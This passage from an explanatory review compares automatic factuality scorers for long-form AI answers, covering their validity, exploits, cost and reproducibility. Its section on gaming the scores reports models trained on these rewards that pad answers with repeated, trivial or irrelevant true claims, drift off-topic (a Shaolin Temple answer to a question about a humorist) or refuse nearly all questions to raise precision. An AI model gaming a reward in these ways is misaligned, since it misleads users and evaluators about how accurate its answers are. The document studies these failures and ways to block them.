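The English results are a weak guide to how the scorers perform in other languages. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept only English prompts, and FActScore's annotators used English Wikipedia. Someone scoring answers in another language would need to check a sample by hand, because the available evidence and the backbone model's ability to read it may both differ.

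### Which texts have human checks?

The table shows where the studies discussed so far compared each method with human judgments. "Yes" means that researchers made this comparison, not that the scorer did well.

| Kind of text | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General questions and open-ended writing | Only an adapted version | Yes | Yes |
| Real chatbot prompts | Verification step only | Verification step only | Yes, on samples of claims |
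| Vaccine adjuvants and catalysis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short stories | No | Mainly claim extraction | Mainly claim extraction |

VeriScore has the broadest supporting evidence, partly because the audit by Amatya and colleagues went beyond biographies. The evidence for FActScore comes almost entirely from biographies. Using it elsewhere means changing how it finds a Wikipedia article, which makes it a different scorer from the one Min and colleagues validated.

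## Can a score rise without the answers becoming more accurate?

Most human checks of these scorers use answers that nobody designed to score well. But when developers train a model on a score, the model can learn to exploit any weakness in the scorer and score higher without giving more accurate answers.

Suppose a biography has 10 claims, 6 of them supported. Its factual precision is 60%, and its F1@20 is 2 × 6 ÷ (10 + 20), or 40%. The model then adds 10 true but useless claims. Precision rises to 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, and F1@20 rises to 2 × 16 ÷ (20 + 20), also 80%, although the 4 unsupported claims are still there. F1@20 rises more than precision because the added claims also count towards recall.

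### Four ways to gain points

The simplest way to pad a response is to repeat a claim. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that a model could get perfect precision by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. Repetition also helps a response avoid the FActScore software's penalty for having fewer than 10 facts. VeriScore can also give credit for near-duplicates. Amatya and colleagues found that, in one biography, it had counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman.

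A model can also state trivial facts, for example that a footballer plays football. All three scorers give such a claim as much credit as a date or an award. VeriScore's rule that claims must be verifiable doesn't exclude trivial facts, because they are easy to verify.

Adding true but irrelevant facts is most effective at raising scores on VeriScore, which searches the whole web and has no relevance check. SAFE has a relevance check, but the check performed poorly when Song and colleagues tested it. FActScore's automatic version has some protection because it checks facts only against the subject's own article.

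A model gets a higher FActScore by declining hard questions because the formula leaves out refusals. A model that scores 80% on well-known people and 20% on obscure ones averages 50% if there are equal numbers of each. If it declines every question about the obscure people, it scores 80%.

A score that leaves out refusals can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. Amatya and colleagues examined one such case, the released model of a training method called KnowRL. On 500 short questions, its accuracy on those it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

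F1@K prevents this by giving a response with no supported claims a score of zero. When Luo and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to decline when unsure, the average VeriScore of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.5 to 24.2.

| Way to gain points | FActScore | SAFE with F1@K | VeriScore with F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fact | Open | Open | Open to near-duplicates |
| Stating trivial facts | Open | Open | Open |
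| Adding irrelevant facts | Partly protected by using one article | Partly protected by the relevance check | Open |
| Declining hard questions | Open | Protected | Protected |

A text's wording may also mislead the verifier. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested programs that compare a summary with its source. Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" raised the scores given by several specialized checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did. A prompted GPT-4o mini was much less affected. The study didn't include FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore, but it suggests that small verifiers trained for the task need testing against such manipulation.

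### How Core selects claims

Core, the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose, fits between claim extraction and verification. It tries to keep only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other:

1. The scorer extracts claims as usual.
2. A language model compares the claims in pairs. If one follows from the other, Core can keep only one of them.
3. Core compares each claim with a list of obvious statements. For biographies, these might say that the subject is a person, exists and breathes. A second model estimates how probable the claim is given each statement, and Core uses the highest probability to set the claim's weight.
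4. An optimization program chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, without including any pair that step 2 ruled out. It also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the original text.
5. The scorer verifies only the chosen claims.

The weight in step 3 is:

weight = −log(highest estimated probability)

A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. Core therefore selects "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" over "Michael Collins was a pilot". It drops claims that follow from the obvious statements.

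The weights also discourage a model from listing every possible answer. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the sentence gives one true claim and one false one, for a precision of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the precision is zero.

Core can also use a language model to filter out irrelevant claims. Core does not address refusals, because it only selects among the claims in an answer.

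### Testing Core on repetitive and trivial text

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write bad biographies. They wrote biographies of five people by hand, some full of obvious facts and others repetitive, and had Mistral 7B produce many more in the same styles. They then trained Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the results. The table shows factual precision on biographies.

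| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored higher than Mistral's normal ones on both scorers. GPT-2 gained less from repetition, perhaps because a model must know at least one fact about a person to benefit from repeating it.

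In a second test, the researchers altered about half the supported claims in ordinary biographies to make them false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never outscored the originals when Core was used.

These results show that Core blocks the tricks it was built to block. They don't show that its scores are closer to human judgment, because the researchers collected no human verdicts. Core also lowered SAFE's score for normal medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The drop may be a fair correction for obvious claims, or Core may be discarding useful ones. The tests didn't include VeriScore.

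### Scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model these tricks without anyone intending it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If padding raises the score, training can reinforce it.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers designed a reward with three parts to prevent such answers:

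reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

S is the number of supported claims and T the total, both from a faster version of VeriScore. The first part measures precision, and the second rewards detail. J represents relevance and overall quality. It is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights of the last two parts. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

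The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Parts of the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
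| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail alone had the highest precision, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. The researchers read these answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Training on relevance as well lowered precision by a few points, but GPT-4o judged the resulting answers better overall.

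The main published model uses precision and relevance but not detail (λ = 0). It raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. This reward still slightly favors longer answers because of the 1 added to T. An answer with a single, supported claim earns 0.5 from the precision part, while one with nine claims, all supported, earns 0.9.

These gains are substantial, but VeriScore provided both the reward and the test scores, using different backbone models. The researchers did no human evaluation, citing the cost.

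In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) also used VeriScore as a reward, but checked the results with a different scorer. The share of unsupported claims in Qwen3 8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, so the improvement wasn't limited to VeriScore. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers blame this drop on irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements.

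The alternative reward gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so extra true facts can't make up for an error. This reward cut unsupported claims to 37.5% and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, at 53.9. On biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

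A model can also earn the all-or-nothing reward by giving very short answers, which contain little to contradict. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model did this when training let it move too far from its original behavior.

Luo and colleagues trained several models with each reward and found that neither raised the average VeriScore of every model. Both rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.5 to about 68, but Qwen3 4B's fell from 60.6 to just under 60 with either one.

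### The October 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tested whether the published gains from five training methods would hold up:

- FLAME trains a model to prefer the more precise of two answers.
- FactAlign, by Huang and Chen, labels whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- KnowRL rewards correct answers to short questions and gives some credit for refusals.
- FactGRPO is the reproduction's name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.
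- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and adjusts the reward accordingly.

The researchers first reran each method in its original setup, as far as the released code and data allowed. They could not fully reproduce any method's results. FLAME, for example, again improved factuality, but the rerun did not support its claim to keep answers equally helpful. A judge preferred its answers to those from standard training 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

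KnowRL's reward can also teach a model to stop answering. A correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Four of the training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. A run that followed the paper's recommended preparation and settings avoided this.

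To compare all five methods fairly, the researchers then applied them to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored its answers to 495 biography prompts and 253 general instructions with VeriScore, and had GPT-4o grade its answers to 1,817 short questions. They also used a language model to label each claim in the long answers as relevant or irrelevant. The table shows precision before and after removing credit for irrelevant claims.

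| Model | Biographies | Relevant claims only | General instructions | Relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Almost none of the methods beat the untrained model. FactGRPO had one small but statistically significant gain of 1.7 points in F1@20 on biographies after the relevance filter. FAITH's lead in precision on biographies is misleading, because its answers were usually a few words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. On general instructions, most of its answers contained no claims, so its precision is 10.1% if those answers count as zero and 78.1% if they are left out.

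Discounting irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions for every model that wrote long answers. Filler claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written by a model trained with FactGRPO. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, a FactGRPO model said it had no information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China, its location and its history of Buddhist learning and kung fu.

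This answer scored 0.84 on the precision part of the reward, while an answer that admitted ignorance and made no claims would have scored 0. The answer came from a first run that left out the relevance part by mistake, but including it would have changed little. Relevance has a weight of only 0.1, so an irrelevant answer loses at most that much. A second run with the full reward had similar scores.

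Training may not have caused the filler. FactGRPO's 36% was the lowest rate among the models that wrote long answers. On biographies, the relevance filter lowered the untrained model's precision by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by only 4.1. The filler was probably there before training, and the reward did little to discourage it. On general instructions, however, the untrained model lost 12.7 points and FactGRPO lost 15.3, so training may have made the problem worse there.

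The reproduction doesn't refute the published gains from FactGRPO either. It used 400 training steps, about a tenth as many as the original, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points in the first run, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. Longer training might have closed some of that gap or taught the model to exploit the reward more.

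The relevance filter also removed too many claims. Among the audited claims on which the two human annotators agreed, they judged 99% of those it kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it removed to be irrelevant. If the 55% rate held for all the answers, the true loss of precision would be a little over half the reported loss, or roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general instructions.

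## What does each method cost, and does it give the same score twice?

SAFE costs far more to run than FActScore or VeriScore, because it takes more steps for each claim and extracts more claims from the same text. Rerunning SAFE or VeriScore can give slightly different results. Scores from all three methods can change much more when researchers switch the backbone model, knowledge source or prompts.

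### Counting the calls

Suppose a response has 15 sentences and each scorer extracts 30 claims from it. FActScore and VeriScore make one model call per sentence to extract claims and one per claim to judge them:

15 + 30 = 45 model calls

SAFE also revises each claim, checks its relevance and, by default, writes five search queries for it. If the relevance check keeps every claim, the total is:

15 + 30 × (1 + 1 + 5 + 1) = 255 model calls

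| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 45 | 255 | 45 |
| Google searches | 0 | 150 | 30 |
| Searches of a stored Wikipedia article | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In practice the gap is wider, because SAFE extracts more claims than VeriScore. Wang and colleagues ran both on the same responses, which averaged 31 sentences. SAFE extracted 94 claims per response and VeriScore 34. By the arithmetic above, SAFE would need about 780 model calls and 470 searches for such a response, and VeriScore about 65 calls and 34 searches.

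The paper lists only 125 calls and 94 searches for SAFE. Those totals match one call per sentence plus one call and one search per claim, so the researchers either ran a shortened version of SAFE or left some of its steps out of the count. Even so, SAFE's models generated almost six times as much text as VeriScore's.

### What researchers have paid

The table shows published costs and times per response. The times are for running one step after another.

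| Test | Scorer | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | FActScore | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | SAFE | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| Song and colleagues, 2024 | VeriScore, prompting GPT-4 and GPT-4o | $2.60 | not given |
| Rajendhran and colleagues, 2025 | VeriScore | $0.017 for searches alone | 1.7 |
| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, 2025 | FActScore | not given | 3.3 |
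| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, 2025 | VeriScore | not given | 3.9 |

At the rates Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025, scoring 500 biographies would cost about $10 with FActScore and $250 with SAFE. If each ran one step at a time, FActScore would finish in under six hours and SAFE in about ten days.

The $2.60 for VeriScore comes from a total of $1,038 for 400 responses. It is more than half the $4 that Min and colleagues paid human fact-checkers per biography in 2023. It is also five times the figure for SAFE, although SAFE needs far more calls. This doesn't mean that VeriScore is the more expensive method, because the two tests differed in several ways:

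- Song and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were expensive in 2024. A scorer's bill depends heavily on its backbone models.
- Their responses came from eight kinds of prompts and averaged 40 sentences, partly because they included short stories. VeriScore makes an extraction call for every sentence, even in a story with almost no claims. Zhao and colleagues scored biographies with about 44 atomic facts each.
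- Zhao and colleagues calculated costs from OpenAI's and Serper's prices. If they ran FActScore's verifier on their own hardware, as they did for the Wikipedia step of their own scorer, the $0.021 leaves out the cost of that hardware.

Song and colleagues' open-weight models avoid these bills. On one GPU, extraction took about four hours for 400 responses, or 36 seconds per response. Verification took about two hours for 10,000 claims, or 22 seconds per 30 claims.

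Running calls in parallel affects the time more than choosing between FActScore and VeriScore. In the last test in the table, parallel calls cut the time to about 11 seconds for both scorers. FActScore made more searches (52 per response, compared with 33), but VeriScore sent its models six times as much text, probably because its prompts repeat long worked examples.

### One pass instead of sixty calls

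VeriScore is still slow for someone who needs to score thousands of responses during training. Rajendhran and colleagues give the example of an average response with 14 sentences and 23 claims, which needs 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. Their faster version, VeriFastScore, replaces these 60 calls with 14 searches and a single model call:

1. The program searches Google with each sentence of the response, before extracting any claims.
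2. It joins the snippets into one body of evidence, with about 186 snippets on average.
3. A trained version of Llama 3.1 8B reads the response and all the evidence, then lists every verifiable claim with the label "supported" or "unsupported".

The model learned this task from VeriScore's claims and labels. Prompting a general model didn't work nearly as well. When given three examples, GPT-4o found no claims in about 29% of the responses.

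Searching with whole sentences saves money but can produce worse queries, because many sentences contain pronouns instead of names. Searches for the other sentences may find the missing evidence. VeriFastScore's results included 17% of the web addresses that VeriScore found, but for about 60% of claims the two methods had at least one address in common.

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall and 9.9 times as fast excluding search time. The average times in their paper imply smaller gains. Total time fell from 104 seconds to 23 (4.5 times as fast), and time excluding search fell from 83 seconds to 9.5 (8.7 times as fast). They may have averaged the speed-ups for individual responses, which could give higher figures.

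The next table shows how closely VeriFastScore reproduced VeriScore's output. The first column uses the evidence VeriScore gathered for each claim, and the second uses evidence from sentence searches, as VeriFastScore does in practice. The second column also covers only one of the two sets of prompts.

| | Evidence for each claim | Evidence for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim and same label | 71.6% | 66% |
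| Same claim, different label | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Claim missing | 12.3% | 15% |
| Correlation between response scores | 0.87 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o mini judged whether two claims matched and counted paraphrases as matches. When only identical wording counted, the 71.6% fell to 23.7%. Models' average scores agreed more closely than scores for single responses, with a correlation of 0.94. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a particular claim has support.

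All these figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with the truth. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that VeriScore rejects many supported claims. A scorer that corrected those mistakes would look less accurate in the table than one that repeated them.

Two other tests used human judgments. One of the VeriFastScore researchers checked 401 claims the model had extracted from 21 responses and found about 8.5% of the labels wrong, mostly because the model had labeled unsupported claims as supported. The model also missed claims in about six of the responses, and in about three of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. In the larger sentence-level test by Wang and colleagues, VeriFastScore scored less than three points below VeriScore with GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the faster method is only slightly less accurate.

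The two scorers' F1 scores may also differ because of the recall formula. The one printed in the VeriFastScore paper counts all extracted claims, while VeriScore's counts only supported ones. For a response with 20 claims, 10 of them supported, F1@20 would be 0.67 with the VeriFastScore formula and 0.50 with VeriScore's.

### Replacing models that are closed or gone

FActScore's original program depends on InstructGPT to extract atomic facts, and the LLaMA weights for its cheaper verifier are no longer easy to obtain. Lage and Ostermann therefore built OpenFActScore, which follows the same steps but can use any compatible model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

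They tested four models on each step. For extraction, they measured how similar each model's atomic facts were to the human-corrected ones. Gemma and Olmo were almost tied (0.867 and 0.864 out of 1), and Qwen was last (0.619). For verification, they gave each model the facts that people had already labeled and compared the resulting scores.

| Verifier | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
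|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

Changing only the verifier moved ChatGPT's score by as much as 29 points, but all four verifiers ranked the three systems in the same order as the human annotators. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma for verification and Olmo for extraction. Olmo was slightly worse than Gemma at extraction, but its developers have published its training data and methods.

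The complete OpenFActScore program ranked ten models in the same order as FActScore's ChatGPT variant, but its scores were 8 to 25 points lower than that variant's and 4 to 14 points lower than the LLaMA variant's. It is a good replacement for ranking models, but its scores are not directly comparable with published FActScores.

Much of the difference probably comes from extraction. On the labeled facts, Gemma scored ChatGPT's biographies about 5 points lower than FActScore's ChatGPT verifier had. When Olmo extracted the facts from a larger set of biographies, the gap grew to 25 points. The verifier was the same in both cases, but the biographies differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extraction.

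### What changes between runs

Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. This is a strict test, since one reworded claim makes two lists different, and many such changes won't affect the score. The result also matters for interpreting VeriFastScore's 71.6%, because two runs of VeriScore wouldn't agree perfectly either. However, the paper doesn't report what share of individual claims matched between the runs.

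They also scored one model twice with a SAFE-based scorer, and its score shifted by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.05 to +5.04. They first compared Huang and Chen's trained model with its starting point by scoring the two separately, and found a gain of 2.72 points, which is within that interval. Scoring both models together gave almost the same gain, but with a narrower interval, from 1.28 to 4.15, which excludes zero. A small difference between models is therefore much easier to trust when both are scored in the same session.

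Switching to the LongFact prompts regenerated in 2026 shifted the score by 19 points, seven times the gain from training. The released code for Huang and Chen's method uses these new prompts.

An open-weight model removes one source of variation, because its owner can't update or retire the copy on a user's machine. Song and colleagues designed the open-weight version of VeriScore to always give the same output for the same input. But Google's search results can still change, which changes the verifier's input.

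Many researchers also change the backbone and the knowledge source but keep the scorer's name. The table shows three versions of VeriScore.

| Version | Backbone models | Evidence for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Up to ten Google results |
| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5 72B | Ten passages from a local copy of Wikipedia |
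| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Four passages from saved documents |

These are sensible ways to save money or keep the evidence fixed, but they can change how well the scorer works. In the test by Wang and colleagues, VeriScore's balanced accuracy on answers to ExpertQA's questions was 70.1% with GPT-4o mini but 48.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is slightly worse than guessing.

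### What a paper needs to report

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates and releasing code that matches the paper. To let readers compare a score with one from another paper, researchers need to state:

- The backbone models: the exact version that extracts claims and the exact version that judges them, with settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies.
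- The knowledge source: one article, all of Wikipedia, snippets or full pages, and how many passages the verifier reads for each claim.
- The dates: when the searches took place or which copy of Wikipedia the scorer used, and which version of the prompts the models answered.
- K: its value, how the researchers chose it, and whether recall counts all claims or only supported ones.
- The abstention rule: whether refusals and other responses without claims score zero or drop out of the average, and how many there were.
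- The claim counts: how many claims the scorer extracted from an average response and how many it found support for. With both numbers, a reader can estimate F1 at a different K.
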